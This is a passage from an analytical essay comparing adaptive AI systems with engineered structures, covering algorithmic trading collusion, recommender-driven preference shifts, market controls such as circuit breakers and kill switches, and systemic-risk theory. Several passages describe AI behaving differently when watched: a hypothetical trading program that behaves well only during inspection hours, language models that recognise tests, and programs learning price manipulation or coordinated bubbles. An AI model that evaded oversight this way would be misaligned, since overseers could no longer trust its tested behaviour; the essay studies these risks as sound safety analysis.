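Speculators with the same private information also have a reason to limit their trading. Suppose two speculators learn that an asset is worth D more than its usual price, and each unit they buy raises the price by λ. If they compete, each buys D/(3λ), the price rises by 2D/3, and each earns D²/(9λ). If each buys only D/(4λ), the price rises by D/2 and each earns D²/(8λ), which is one-eighth more. But either could then earn more by buying slightly more.

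In *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025) replaced the speculators in a simulated market with Q-learning programs. The programs often learned to hold back from trading aggressively, through one of two mechanisms. When many other investors ignored news about the asset's value, which mechanism appeared depended mainly on the amount of random trading.

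When there was little random trading in the market, the programs learned a price trigger. If the price moved too far from its usual path, they all traded aggressively in the next round, which cost everyone money. The researchers tested this by adding unexpected orders of various sizes. An order equal to 0.25 percent of a speculator's average trade had no effect. Orders of 2.5, 11.5 and 15 percent all set off a similar burst of aggressive trading, which had mostly faded a round later. The programs reacted even though no speculator had started trading more aggressively, because they could observe only the price and not what had moved it.

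Dou and colleagues then removed the previous price from the programs' inputs, and the extra profits disappeared. This is stronger evidence than the retaliation alone because it shows that the profits depended on access to the previous price. It still doesn't prove that the punishment would deter every departure. Their check found that no *local* departure was profitable, but the pricing programs of 2020 also looked stable until someone searched for larger departures.

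With a lot of random trading, the programs ignored the added orders but earned extra profits anyway. Dou and colleagues trace this to a bias in learning. Suppose a program buys heavily just as random buyers push up the price. It loses money, lowers its estimate of what heavy buying earns, and stops doing it, so the estimate stays low. If random sellers had made the same trade unusually profitable, the program would have repeated it, and the estimate would have come down to a realistic level. Bad luck therefore distorts the estimates for longer than good luck does. The effect is strongest for large trades, because their results vary most, so the programs end up trading cautiously.

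More random trading weakens the price trigger but strengthens the learning bias. Making the programs forget faster also strengthens the bias, because a single bad result then counts for more. Hiding recent prices might disrupt a price trigger, but a regulator would have no reason to expect it to affect biased learning. Dou and colleagues call the price-trigger mechanism "artificial intelligence" and biased learning "artificial stupidity," and both make prices less informative.

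In his Bloomberg Law column *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, Brown (2025) objects to calling any of this collusion, which he takes to mean a secret agreement. He has a point about the biased programs, which don't meet Harrington's definition either. But the name matters less than how fast the programs learn. The simulations took between 20 million and 50 billion rounds to settle. At a thousand rounds a second, that is from one trading day to more than eight years, and real markets don't stay the same for eight years.

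### What planning adds

A Q-learning program acts by reading a row of its table, without looking ahead. Anything it has learned about the future is already in the numbers. Dou and Goldstein have since studied trading programs that explicitly anticipate how today's trades will affect later conditions. In *AI Trading in Financial Markets*, Goldstein (2026) calls the older kind "reactive Q-learning" and the newer one "AI planning."

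The new simulations include investors who buy because the price has been rising. According to Dou (2026), in *Financial Market Fragility in the Era of AI Planning*, speculators who want to exploit these investors by creating a bubble together face two obstacles. First, once the price is far above the asset's value, each speculator gains by selling before the others do. Second, if one speculator fails to help early on, no large bubble forms, so the others have little to take away from that speculator as punishment.

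The planning programs overcame both obstacles without communicating. When good news arrived, they bought heavily together, drew in the investors who follow rising prices, and then sold to them as the price returned to the asset's true value. They did the reverse with bad news. The reactive programs didn't follow this pattern. Trading this way makes prices overshoot the news, which is worse for stability than the slow price response that holding back causes.

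But planning may not be necessary for every kind of manipulation. *Can Reinforcement Learning Efficiently Discover Price Manipulation?* (2026) reports that a single trading program learned to make money by moving the price, without being given a model of how the market worked. It learned this even from fairly little training data, as long as prices weren't too volatile. The Wharton result is therefore best read as evidence about coordinated bubbles, which require several programs to take the right actions in the right order.

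Goldstein argues that experiments like these carry over to real markets better than experiments on people do, because the programs cannot tell a laboratory from the field. This is a fair claim about Q-learning, which is indifferent to oversight because its table does not record whether it is being studied. The same assumption would be risky for language models, which increasingly recognize tests. Even a program that behaves identically in both places will produce different results if the real market reacts differently.

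Goldstein also acknowledges that no available data show which traders use which algorithms, so nobody can check how common any of this is. In his 2024 speech *Monsters in the deep?*, Jonathan Hall, a member of the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, warned that trading programs might learn to amplify shocks, though he described this as a possible future, not something he was seeing in markets. Jakubowski (2026) reports in *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress* that Hall repeated the warning in November 2026 and also mentioned collusion.

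### Do recommenders make people predictable?

In his 2019 book *Human Compatible*, Stuart Russell made a similar argument about social media. He wrote that an algorithm that maximizes clicks does best by changing users so that their clicks become easier to predict. He added that people with extreme political views tend to be more predictable, so the algorithm may push users toward extremes.

Whether training rewards a system for changing a user's tastes depends on the period over which the system gets credit for clicks. Suppose a site shows a user one item a day and she clicks half the time. It could instead spend ten days showing her material that she clicks only 40 percent of the time, but that makes her so devoted to one subject that she clicks 90 percent of the time afterward. Over 30 days, the second approach brings an average of 22 clicks instead of 15. A system that gets credit for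 the whole month may find this approach, but one that gets credit only for the immediate click will avoid it because it expects fewer clicks on each of the first ten days.

*Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, a 2020 paper by David Krueger, Tegan Maharaj and Jan Leike, showed that training can unintentionally produce programs that act for later reward. The researchers gave learning programs a repeated choice in which one action always earned a higher immediate reward but reduced the next one. Training counted only the immediate reward, so the programs should have chosen that action every time. But when the researchers added an outer loop that periodically replaced the worst-performing programs with copies of the best, some programs gave up immediate reward to improve their future conditions. The outer loop compared performance over many steps, so it favored programs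 that happened to do this.

Some Q-learning programs did the same even without an outer loop, probably for much the same reason that memoryless sellers keep prices high. Suppose the selfish action adds 1 to the reward now and subtracts 2 on the next step. A program that mostly avoids the action averages about 0 per step, while one that mostly takes it averages about −1. If the program's estimates come from stretches of mostly one behavior or the other, the selfish action looks worse, even though taking it would increase the reward on any given step.

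Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news site, where recommenders with the outer loop predicted clicks better and changed their users more. Their remedy was to move the programs between environments periodically, so that each one's influence on its surroundings benefited another program. Like rematching pricing programs with strangers, this breaks the link between a program's effect on its surroundings and what it later gains from them.

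Companies have outer loops too. When a site tests two versions of a recommender on separate groups of users and keeps the one with more engagement after a month, it rewards any lasting change that made one group click more. This can happen without anyone intending it, even if the recommender itself is trained only on immediate clicks.

In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022), Micah Carroll and colleagues, including Russell, trained a model on past interactions to predict how users' preferences would change under a new recommender. In simulations, recommenders that optimized for long-run engagement moved users toward preferences that were easier to satisfy. Penalizing departures from a set of "safe" changes reduced this effect while keeping much of the engagement. One candidate for "safe" was how preferences would have developed without the system's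 interference. That is simple to define for simulated users, but nobody can observe it directly on a platform where people have used recommenders for years.

Claims that algorithms manipulate people tend to conflate three statements: that training rewards an effect, that the system produces it, and that the system plans it. The evidence for each statement is very different.

| Effect | Training rewards it | The system does it | The system plans it |
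| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| High prices between simulated sellers | Yes | Yes | No, it reads a table |
| Bubbles from simulated planning programs | Yes | Yes | Yes, by design |
| Easier-to-satisfy users in simulations | Yes, with long-run rewards | Yes | Not necessarily |
| More predictable users on a real platform | Plausibly | Not established | No public evidence |

There is a reasonably good case that training on real platforms could reward changing people's preferences. In 2019 Google researchers described live tests on YouTube of SlateQ, a form of Q-learning that credits recommendations for long-term engagement. The tests show that a large platform has tried the kind of training Russell worried about, but not that any of the reward came from changing people's preferences.

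There is less evidence that recommender systems actually make people more predictable. The 2023 experiment on X found that the platform's algorithm changed whom people followed and some of their political opinions, but neither result shows that people became more predictable. A platform could test this by keeping a long-running holdout group without the recommender and training a fixed prediction method equally on both groups. It could then measure whether the method becomes more accurate for users with the recommender than for those without it. Even if it did, this would not show that the recommender had planned the change, because it might have learned through trial and error to repeat behavior that was rewarded.

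### Telling a habit from a plan

Psychologists had to solve a version of this problem with rats. In 1981 Christopher Adams and Anthony Dickinson trained rats to press a lever for sugar pellets, and separately made some of them ill after eating the pellets. They then returned the rats to the lever but delivered no pellets. Rats that had learned to dislike the pellets pressed less, although pressing had never made them ill. Adams later found that rats with much more training kept pressing anyway, apparently out of habit.

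The same test works on the earlier pricing program that charges 1.90, whose entries are 6.74 for staying there and 6.47 for cutting to 1.60. Suppose that its rival stops retaliating, and researchers repeatedly start the program in the situation just after a cut, without ever letting it make the cut itself. It learns that this situation now leads to better results, and the best entry in that row rises from 6.20 to 6.74. Back at 1.90, a Q-learning program's entry for the cut is still 6.47, so it stays there. A program that plans would recalculate the cut's value as 0.399 + 0.95 × 6.74, or 6.80, and undercut at once.

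The test is therefore whether the system changes an early action after it learns about a later consequence but before it tries that action again. The simple Q-learning programs in the pricing and trading experiments would fail this test. The Wharton planning programs should pass it, since they are built to anticipate later conditions. A company could run a version of the test on a recommender without involving any users. It would change the system's information about what users do next week, keep today's expected clicks the same, and check whether today's recommendations changed.

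Passing this test would still not show that a system has a model of other people. A trading program may predict how prices respond to its orders just as a ship's computer predicts the tide. To test for such a model, the researchers would have to change another party's intentions and see whether the program responds before the change affects any price. For instance, a rival might announce on Friday that it will ignore price cuts from Monday. A program that models the rival might prepare over the weekend to cut its own prices, while one that predicts only prices would have no basis for doing so. A language-model trader could at least read the announcement, but the Q-learning programs have no input that could carry it. Goldstein and Dou describe coordination through prices, so their results give no reason to think that the planning programs would respond to the announcement either.

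The same test applies to strategy toward operators if a regulator replaces the rival. Trial-and-error learning could come close to passing it but still fail. Suppose an exchange inspects trading only in the mornings and stops any program it catches manipulating prices. If a Q-learning program's inputs include the time of day, the values in its table for manipulation will fall in the morning rows and stay high in the afternoon rows. The program would behave well whenever the inspectors were at work, even though it had no information that inspectors exist. If they switched to afternoons, it would keep behaving well only in the mornings until enough penalties had changed its table.

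## Controls and what they assume about the system

Inspecting a program every morning is a poor control if the program can learn the time of day. Exchanges, brokers and regulators have better controls: hard limits, trading halts, kill switches, advance approval of changes, continuous monitoring and human supervision. Each compensates for the failure of at least one of the five assumptions that engineers can make about a bridge, but also depends on other assumptions among the five. Nearly all of these controls work best on a system that does not anticipate them.

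### Limits on prices and orders

A hard limit blocks certain actions regardless of what led to them. If engineers can rule out a system's worst actions, they don't need to predict everything it will do, so it matters less whether its behavior is fixed. NASA's rocket controller has a limit of this kind on its gain.

In the US stock market, the limit up-limit down (LULD) plan gives each share a price band, and exchanges must prevent trades outside it. The Securities and Exchange Commission approved the plan in 2012 in response to the flash crash. According to the LULD Plan Operating Committee's *Annual Report for 2025* (2026), the band for shares in large companies extends 5 percent either side of the average price over the previous five minutes. The band is 10 percent for most smaller companies and 20 percent for shares priced between 75 cents and $3. Some bands double in the last 25 minutes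 of the day.

Because the band moves with the price, it limits how fast a share can fall but not how far. A share that lost 3 percent every five minutes would never touch its band, yet it would be down 31 percent after an hour. Allowing this is sensible because the company may have become less valuable, and a fixed floor would then stop people from trading at the right price.

The SEC's market access rule, adopted in November 2010, requires brokers to block orders that would exceed a preset credit or capital threshold, as well as orders that look erroneous or duplicated. Each firm sets its own limits, and its chief executive must certify the controls every year.

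The threshold has to cover a firm's total orders. A limit on each order would rely on individually safe orders also being safe together, but a million small orders can do as much damage as one huge one. Limits also rely on the system not trying to avoid oversight. If an exchange reviewed every order above 1,000 shares, a trader who wanted to avoid review could send orders of 999 shares.

### Trading halts

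The price bands can also stop trading. When the best offer to sell falls to the bottom of the band, or the best offer to buy rises to the top, the share enters a limit state. If nobody accepts or cancels that offer within 15 seconds, the exchange pauses trading in the share for five minutes. The LULD Plan Operating Committee counted 97,195 limit states in 2025, and about one in nine led to a pause.

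A halt helps when a system's surroundings depend on what it does. Prices cannot move during a trading halt, so programs that react to prices have nothing new to react to, and people have time to decide whether to buy. The five-second halt of 2010 seems to have worked this way, but a halt is useful only if buyers turn up.

The plan for overnight trading allows for this difficulty. The SEC's *Joint Industry Plan; Order Granting Approval of the Twenty-Seventh Amendment* (August 2026) approves bands of 20 percent for the hours between 9 p.m. and 4 a.m., when few people trade, and gives December 6 as the expected starting date. Hitting an overnight band will not cause an automatic pause. An exchange can still choose to halt a share, but the halt will last for the rest of the overnight session, so that trading resumes when more buyers and sellers are likely to be around.

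### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

On August 1, 2012, the broker Knight Capital lost more than $460 million because it could not stop its software. Knight handled about a tenth of trading in US-listed shares. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) traces the loss to Power Peg, code that Knight had stopped using in 2003 but never deleted.

Knight's order router divided each customer's order into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. Power Peg originally used a counter to stop sending orders once the customer had all the shares requested. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the router's code and did not test Power Peg again. In July 2012 Knight's staff wrote new code to replace Power Peg and reused the yes-or-no setting that had once switched Power Peg on. A technician failed to copy the new code to one of the router's eight servers, and nobody checked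 the technician's work.

When the market opened, seven servers worked correctly. On the eighth, the reused setting switched on Power Peg. Its counter no longer worked, so it kept sending orders after customers' orders had been filled. Over 45 minutes, 212 customer orders led to 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Knight was left with about $3.5 billion of shares it had not meant to buy, and had sold about $3.15 billion of shares it did not own. In 37 of the stocks, the price moved more than 10 percent while Knight accounted for over half the trading.

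The router did not learn or adapt, and the fault was a lack of feedback. Another part of Knight's system had recorded that the customers' orders were complete, but the router never received that information.

Several controls came close to catching the problem. Starting at about 8:01 a.m., Knight's system sent staff 97 e-mails that mentioned the error "Power Peg disabled." Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally did not read them. The account that collected the unwanted shares had a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected it to anything that could block orders. At the average pace of those 45 minutes, the position would have passed $2 million in about one second. Knight's main risk monitor showed positions but not their limits, and it fell behind when trading was heavy.

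Knight also had no procedure for disconnecting a malfunctioning system, so its engineers looked for the fault while the router kept trading. They removed the new code from the seven servers that had been working, which activated Power Peg on those servers too. Knight later paid $12 million to settle the case, which the SEC (2013) described as its first enforcement action under the market access rule.

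### Kill switches

RTS 6, the European Union's standard for firms that trade by algorithm, requires the kind of stop that Knight lacked. Under the version adopted in July 2016, a firm must be able to immediately cancel all its unexecuted orders at every exchange. It must also limit how many times a strategy can repeat itself. When a strategy reaches that limit, the system must shut down until a designated member of staff turns it back on. At 19,000 trades per order, Knight's router would probably have reached any sensible limit very early.

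People can use a kill switch without understanding what has gone wrong, so it can help with both unexpected behavior and safe parts that combine badly. However, it relies on an outside operator having enough information to use it in time, and on the system being safe once it stops. Canceling Knight's remaining orders would not have disposed of the shares it had already bought. Switching off an aircraft's only flight controller may be worse than leaving it on, which is one reason Rohrs and colleagues wanted adaptive controllers to have a stable backup.

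The system's indifference to oversight also matters to these controls. Knight's engineers could assume that the router would not try to stop them from unplugging it.

### Approving changes in advance

A kill switch stops a system after a bad change has reached the market. Regulators would rather catch the change earlier, but fully reviewing every update to a system that keeps learning would be slow. For medical devices that use AI, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) offers a compromise called a predetermined change control plan. It finalized its guidance on these plans in December 2024.

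The manufacturer submits the plan with the device. The plan describes the changes the manufacturer expects to make, explains how it will carry out and test each one, and assesses the benefits and risks. If the FDA authorizes the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application, provided it follows the agreed procedure. The manufacturer proposes the criteria and the FDA decides whether they are good enough; the guidance does not set one numerical threshold for all devices. For example, a plan for software that detects tumors in X-rays might allow retraining on images from new hospitals, but only if the new version finds at least 95 percent of the tumors in a fixed test set and raises no more false alarms than the old one.

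The plan permits a range of behavior instead of requiring fixed behavior. It assumes that the system won't change its surroundings so much that the test stops being relevant. An X-ray does not change because a program has read it, although doctors may start to order different scans once they trust the program. A similar plan would offer much weaker protection for a recommender, because each new version changes what people watch.

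RTS 6 addresses part of this problem by requiring firms to launch a trading algorithm under preset limits, such as the number of orders it can send and the size of the position it can build. A limited launch exposes the algorithm to a real market at lower risk. It can still fail to reveal a fault that appears only at scale, just as a test with 50 walkers would not have revealed the sway of the Millennium Bridge.

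### Monitoring and the supervisor who rarely acts

Continuous monitoring covers some of what pre-launch tests leave out, because it tracks the whole system in its real environment. A recommender's holdout group is one form. RTS 6 requires a trading firm's monitoring system to raise alerts within five seconds of the relevant event, and it assigns monitoring to both the trader in charge and an independent risk function.

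A person who reacts within five seconds is quick, but still slow for a market. Just before the halt in 2010, high-frequency traders were trading nearly 10,000 contracts every five seconds. Monitoring also relies on the fault showing up in what people measure. In the 1985 simulations of adaptive controllers, the output looked settled while the gain was climbing toward instability.

After an alert, someone usually has to decide what to do. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained why people do this badly. Designers automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave the rest to the operator. The operator has to watch a process in which little happens, but people cannot sustain that kind of attention for more than about half an hour. Without practice, operators also lose their manual skills and the knowledge they need to work out what is wrong. When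 the automatic system fails, they have to solve an unusually difficult problem while out of practice.

Bainbridge also pointed out that a good automatic controller can hide a developing fault by compensating for it. The operator learns of the fault only when the controller can no longer compensate. Her last irony was that the most reliable systems may require the most spending on training, because their operators get so few chances to learn on the job.

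Knight's engineers had much the same problem she described, and each minute cost about $10 million. But people can supervise a fast system well if someone has made the hard decisions beforehand. In March 2020, as the pandemic spread, US share prices fell far enough on four days to halt the whole stock market. The futures exchange in Chicago had no automatic link to those halts, so its staff waited on a conference call for the announcement and then stopped trading by hand. *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021) found that this took about a minute each time, and that about 4,400 contracts traded in the gaps. The staff did not have to diagnose anything, because the call was open before prices reached the threshold and the rules specified what to do.

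Human supervision can handle situations that designers did not foresee, but it relies on the operator being outside the system. Knight's engineers became part of the feedback loop once they began changing a live system in response to what it was doing.

### China's four-day circuit breaker

Knight's router had no information about the limits that should have stopped it. Investors do know about the rules of their market, and this can matter a great deal, as China's regulators found in January 2016.

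The CSI 300, an index of large Chinese companies, fell 45 percent between June and August 2015. To prevent another crash, regulators introduced a market-wide circuit breaker on January 1, 2016. A 5 percent move from the previous day's close would halt trading for 15 minutes, and a 7 percent move would end trading for the day. Jian, Zhu and colleagues describe what followed in *Intraday price jumps, market liquidity, and the magnet effect of circuit breakers*.

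On January 4, the first trading day under the rule, the index was down 5 percent at 1:12 p.m., and trading halted for 15 minutes. Less than seven minutes after it resumed, the fall reached 7 percent and the market closed. On January 7, the first halt came at 9:42 a.m. and the market closed at about 9:58. The trading day lasted 29 minutes (Cendrowski, 2016, *China's Trading Day Only Lasted 29 Minutes*), and the halt took up more than half of it. Regulators suspended the breaker the next day. The market lost more than 10 percent of its value in the four days the breaker was in operation.

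Bloomberg's *China's seven-minute selling frenzy that shook global markets* (2016) describes investors on January 4 rushing to sell before the full closure could lock them in. Trading volume after the first halt was the highest of the day. A program could have learned to sell early by trial and error, but only after many halts. These investors had never been through a halt under this rule. If they sold to avoid the closure, they were acting on a prediction of how the exchange would respond.

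Chen, Petukhov and Wang (2017), in *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers*, offer a theory of why this happens even when nobody panics. In their model, two investors disagree about a share's prospects. Suppose the optimist owns 90 percent of the wealth and would price the share at 100 if alone in the market, while the pessimist owns the other 10 percent and would price it at 80. In normal trading, the price is close to the wealth-weighted average of 98. The optimist supports that price by borrowing to buy more shares, and can do so safely because they can sell some if the price drops.

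Once the market closes, the optimist cannot sell, so any borrowing risks ruin. The optimist therefore has to stop borrowing before the closure, and the pessimist must hold more shares. The pessimist will do that only at a price of 80. If their wealth were equal, the price would start at about 90 and drop less, so the effect is strongest when pessimists are few.

The optimist foresees this and starts to sell as the price nears the threshold, which pushes the price closer to it. Economists call this the magnet effect. A circuit breaker is supposed to interrupt the loop in which falling prices cause more selling, but in this model it adds another loop near the threshold. It still makes very large daily price swings less likely, but medium-sized ones more likely.

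The theory also implies that regulators will set the threshold badly if they base it on how often prices fell that far in the past. Those prices come from a market without a breaker, and the breaker makes such falls more common. Companies that test a new recommender on clicks from the old one have the same problem.

### Does the threshold really attract selling?

*The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and colleagues, 2024), the published version of the theory, reports data showing that price volatility and trading increase as prices near the threshold, as the theory predicts. Other evidence is mixed, even for China.

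Jian and colleagues found that neither the chance of a further fall nor ordinary volatility rose as the index approached the threshold. Sudden price jumps did become more likely, and people became more eager to trade quickly while the supply of waiting orders stayed about the same. Price jumps did not follow this pattern during a similar fall before the breaker existed. The comparison is useful, but the breaker operated for only four days and halted the market on two of them.

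*Do Circuit Breakers Impede Trading Behavior?* reports no magnet effect between the two Chinese thresholds, although news reports make the effect look strongest there. *Herding and China's market-wide circuit breaker* suggests that investors copied each other before and after the halt on January 4, in a market where individual investors dominated. Copying and anticipation are compatible, since a few people who expected the closure could have started a rush that others joined.

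Evidence from March 2020 mostly counts against a general magnet effect. The MWCB Working Group, made up of exchanges and trading firms, noted that on all four days the index fell further after the halt at 7 percent but stopped short of the next threshold at 13 percent. This is good evidence that the 13 percent threshold did not attract selling, but weaker evidence about the 7 percent threshold. Three of the halts came within six minutes of the market's opening, one after a single second, which left little time to observe trading as the index approached 7 percent.

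The WFE, the exchanges' industry body, found that traders held back from aggressive trading just before those halts. *The Magnet Effect of Price Limits*, by Dong, Chen and colleagues, studied nine halts in six countries that month and found that prices moved faster as they neared the limit. But trading volume fell before most of the halts, whereas the magnet effect theory predicts a surge.

Differences in design may explain some of this disagreement.

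| Rule | First halt | Later halts | After the first halt |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| US, October 27, 1997 | 4.5 percent, for 30 minutes | About 7 percent, for the rest of the day | Market closed 24 minutes after reopening |
| China, January 2016 | 5 percent, for 15 minutes | 7 percent, for the rest of the day | Market closed in under 7 minutes, then in a minute or two |
| US, March 2020 | 7 percent, for 15 minutes | 13 percent, for 15 minutes; 20 percent, for the rest of the day | Index never reached 13 percent |

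In 1997 and 2016, the first halt left investors about two percentage points from a closure that would stop them from trading until the next day, compared with 13 points in 2020. After the 1997 closure, many people in the US markets concluded that the thresholds were too low and too close together, and that this might have added to the selling. The theory fits this pattern, because the optimist sells only to avoid a closure long enough to be dangerous. Three cases are too few to prove this, but anticipation seems to be a serious problem when a long closure is near and a minor one when the next halt is short or far away.

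Regulators could also make a halt harder to anticipate by keeping its threshold secret, but investors would then have to guess it, and cautious ones might leave even earlier. A simple public rule also has drawbacks. In *Breaking news*, Winkelmann and Yao (2026) studied halts in E-mini futures immediately after economic announcements and found that the halts distort prices, mainly by making them overshoot.

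### Circuit breakers for AI traders

The Bank of England is now considering which of these controls would work on AI agents that trade. In a June 2026 speech, *Agents of change*, deputy governor Sarah Breeden asked whether markets might need something like a circuit breaker or kill switch to limit or stop trading if faulty AI models caused a meltdown (Breeden, 2026). She said that trading firms mostly used autonomous AI for lower-risk work such as research, but that this could change quickly. She was doubtful about relying on human supervision, since having a person in the loop for every action an agent takes was unlikely to be realistic. The Bank is using Project Logos to study which features of AI agents could lead to herding.

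When the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee took up the subject on November 19, the use of AI agents in the most important parts of the financial system still appeared limited, according to its *Financial Policy Committee Record* (2026). The committee wanted firms to test and monitor whether agents stay within their objectives and constraints "rather than assuming such alignment". It also wanted people to be able to trace which agent acted, for whom and with what permission, because failures would otherwise be hard to find and contain.

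The committee did not rely on additive safety either, warning that agents could each act as intended and still destabilize the system together. For instance, agents that manage people's savings might all move deposits at once in response to the same news, leaving banks and regulators less time to react. Firms' own controls, including human involvement, would therefore have to evolve, and the authorities would have to assess whether system-wide safeguards were adequate.

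Breeden's idea of a market-wide stop would address this kind of collective failure most directly. Its design would matter more for language-model traders than it did for the programs of 2010, which could use information about a halt only if their owners built that in. A language-model trader can read the exchange's rules and could work out that it should sell before a closure, as Chinese investors apparently did. Some current AI models also behave differently when they appear to be being tested, so good behavior in a simulated halt would be limited evidence about a real one. Regulators could reduce the incentive to rush by keeping the first halts short and the threshold for a full closure far away, which would help whether the traders were people or programs.

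## Where the comparison first fails: the argument premise by premise

Limits, halts and kill switches work best on a system that does not anticipate them. That pattern suggests an argument about how far AI resembles a bridge:

1. "It was tested and it worked" supports "it will work" only where the five assumptions roughly hold: fixed behavior, independent surroundings, additive safety, an outside operator and indifference to oversight.
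2. Adaptive systems break some of these assumptions.
3. Such systems have no model of their operators.
4. So the comparison fails before goal-directedness appears.
5. Engineers can contain the failures as long as the system is indifferent to oversight.
6. So losing that indifference is a change of kind, not of degree.

Some writers think ordinary engineering can deal with all of this. A second group thinks the comparison first fails at the first closed feedback loop, and a third thinks it fails at the first strategic opponent. A fourth doubts that there is a sharp line.

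### How much a clean record proves

Suppose a market has run for 300 days without a crash. If the chance of a crash were 1 percent a day, a run that long would happen only about one time in 20, so the record is decent evidence that the chance is lower. But this inference assumes that conditions stay the same. If programs handle more of the trading each month, day 301 may not resemble the days before it.

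Safety engineers can object that their field gave up such simple reasoning long ago. Nancy Leveson of MIT makes this case in *A powerful new approach to loss prevention* (2026). Older tools treat an accident as a chain of component failures, she writes, but more and more losses involve components that all work as designed. Software doesn't wear out, but it can cause a loss by doing what its developers intended in a situation where that is unsafe.

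Leveson therefore treats safety as a control problem. Her accident model, STAMP, describes a system as a set of feedback loops. In each loop, a human or automatic controller uses a model of the process it controls to choose actions, and updates that model from feedback. A loss occurs when interactions within the system break a safety constraint, such as a maximum reactor pressure. Risk depends on how well the controls can enforce the constraints. Knight Capital's router fits this description because it kept acting as if completed orders were still open.

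Analysts using STPA, the matching method of analysis, first identify the losses to prevent and the hazardous states that could lead to them. They then draw the control structure, look for control actions that would be unsafe in some circumstances, and work out what could cause those actions. For instance, selling a fixed share of recent volume is safe when buyers are plentiful but unsafe when a few fast traders are trading the same contracts among themselves. An analyst could, in principle, have found that hazard before 2010.

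On this view, critics should compare AI with a modern refinery or airliner rather than a passive bridge. *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (2022) argues that Leveson's lessons are central to aviation and healthcare but missing from the AI literature and policy proposals.

The correction is fair, but it supports the first premise. Leveson observes that most accidents follow a change in the assumptions behind a design's safety, and she wants engineers to identify and monitor those assumptions. Her method helps engineers cope once additive safety has failed, but it does not make a clean test record sufficient again.

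Driving tests are a more awkward counterexample. A learner adapts, affects what other drivers do and drives better because an examiner is sitting beside her, yet her license is still some evidence that she can drive safely. But the test is only part of the reason to trust her. Insurers have records of millions of similar drivers, and she would probably be hurt in any crash she caused. The first premise should therefore be limited to tests without such additional support.

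### Feedback without a culprit

The economists Jon Danielsson and Hyun Song Shin wrote about closed loops in their 2003 paper *Endogenous Risk*, opening with the example of the Millennium Bridge. Endogenous risk is the risk from shocks that a system itself generates or amplifies. Banks often measure risk as if prices, like the weather, were unaffected by forecasts.

Suppose a bank wants to lose no more than $10 million on the worst day in a hundred. If daily price changes have a standard deviation of 1 percent, it loses about 2.3 percent on such a day, so it can hold roughly $430 million in shares. If the standard deviation doubles, it can hold only $215 million and must sell half. This is prudent for one bank. When many banks do it, their sales move prices, the measured standard deviation rises, and they have to sell again. The problem would not appear in data from calm years, because the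 banks were not all selling then.

Danielsson and Shin's point holds whether people or programs do the selling, so the word "adaptive" makes the second premise too narrow. The rules used in 2010 were fixed, but they still affected their surroundings. Adaptation can also undermine fixed behavior, as it did in the X-15's controller.

A defender of the comparison could treat the whole stock market as the artifact, but it can't be tested the way a steam engine and its governor can. An engineer can run the engine and governor together on a test bench, whereas a regulator has no separate market to experiment on and influences prices in the real one.

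The AI researcher Andrew Critch takes the idea further in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*. A robust agent-agnostic process tends to happen no matter which agents carry out its steps. His example is a group walking to a restaurant. It hardly matters who is in front, and if one person wanders off, the others keep going and she catches up.

In Critch's main story, companies adopt software that can do their managers' work, and those that refuse fall behind. The automated companies increasingly trade with one another, until people can no longer stop them. The story ends the same way in two variations, one in which engineers lose their jobs before managers and another in which banks automate instead of falling behind. Critch describes competitive pressure as a control loop that keeps the process on track.

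The loops in a market crash amplify a disturbance, whereas Critch's loop cancels one, as a thermostat does. A company that slows down for safety loses business to one that doesn't, and the trend resumes. In the version with automated banks, strict countries end up loosening their rules or losing influence. The operator is then part of the loop, although nothing in the loop needs a model of the operator.

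The stories are hypothetical and assume far more capable software than any of the three cases had. One small part of the idea has some support, because replacing the dominant AI provider with ten equal ones barely changed the worst falls in Kohli's simulated market. Critch declines to call these processes agents, and he thinks we need both to fix individual agents and to change the pressures on them.

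In 2004, the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that machines whose behavior is not fixed create a "responsibility gap." When an ordinary machine causes harm, we blame the manufacturer for a defect or the operator for misuse, because one of them could have foreseen the result. But a machine that learns after delivery may do something that neither could predict or control, so blaming either seems unfair.

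Holding people liable for releasing something unpredictable, as we do with the owner of a tiger, settles who should pay for the damage but not who deserves blame if everyone took reasonable care. The gap doesn't depend on learning either, since the crash of 2010 had no clear culprit although its programs largely followed fixed rules. Political theorists call this the problem of many hands. It matters in practice because if a loop has no owner, measuring its gain may be nobody's job.

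### Strategic people around simple programs

The third premise could mislead us even if a trading program has no model of its operators, because the people around the program act strategically. Firms choose its settings with regulators in mind, investors anticipate trading halts, and video makers study what a recommender promotes. If their strategies caused the failures, the cases don't show that the comparison breaks down without strategy.

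*Multiparty Dynamics and Failure Modes for Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (David Manheim, 2019) gives a good example. Some electricity markets use an optimizer with publicly known criteria to set prices and how much producers generate. An owner of power plants can schedule maintenance so that the optimizer sets prices in the owner's favor, as Enron legally did. Enron did all the planning, using an optimizer that was as passive as a calculator.

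We can answer the objection by asking whether anyone in each loop was anticipating anyone else. The flight controllers are the clearest case, because air has no plans, the pilot and the designers wanted the same thing, and the unstable controllers in the 1985 simulations had no people around them. The simulated pricing programs are also a clear case, because they reached high prices without a manager who wanted to collude.

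The 2010 crash is a mixed example of non-strategic behavior. Navinder Sarao was trying to fool other traders, and firms had tuned their programs, but that tuning was too slow to be part of the feedback during the fall. Recommenders are a weaker example, since companies keep the versions that raise engagement and creators adjust their work to suit the recommender. China's circuit breaker in 2016 is not an example at all. People were acting strategically in that case, and it belongs with the evidence about strategy toward operators.

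Manheim also describes failures that need no strategy. In what he calls accidental steering, several agents change a system in ways that at least one of them did not anticipate. Each change may be harmless or even helpful alone, but together they push the system into a state where past relationships no longer hold. This can happen even when the agents' goals agree.

The third premise therefore holds for the programs, but some cases support the fourth better than others. Aircraft and simulations are better evidence that the comparison fails even without strategy, while markets and recommenders are mainly useful for showing that such failures matter.

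### Degrees of agency

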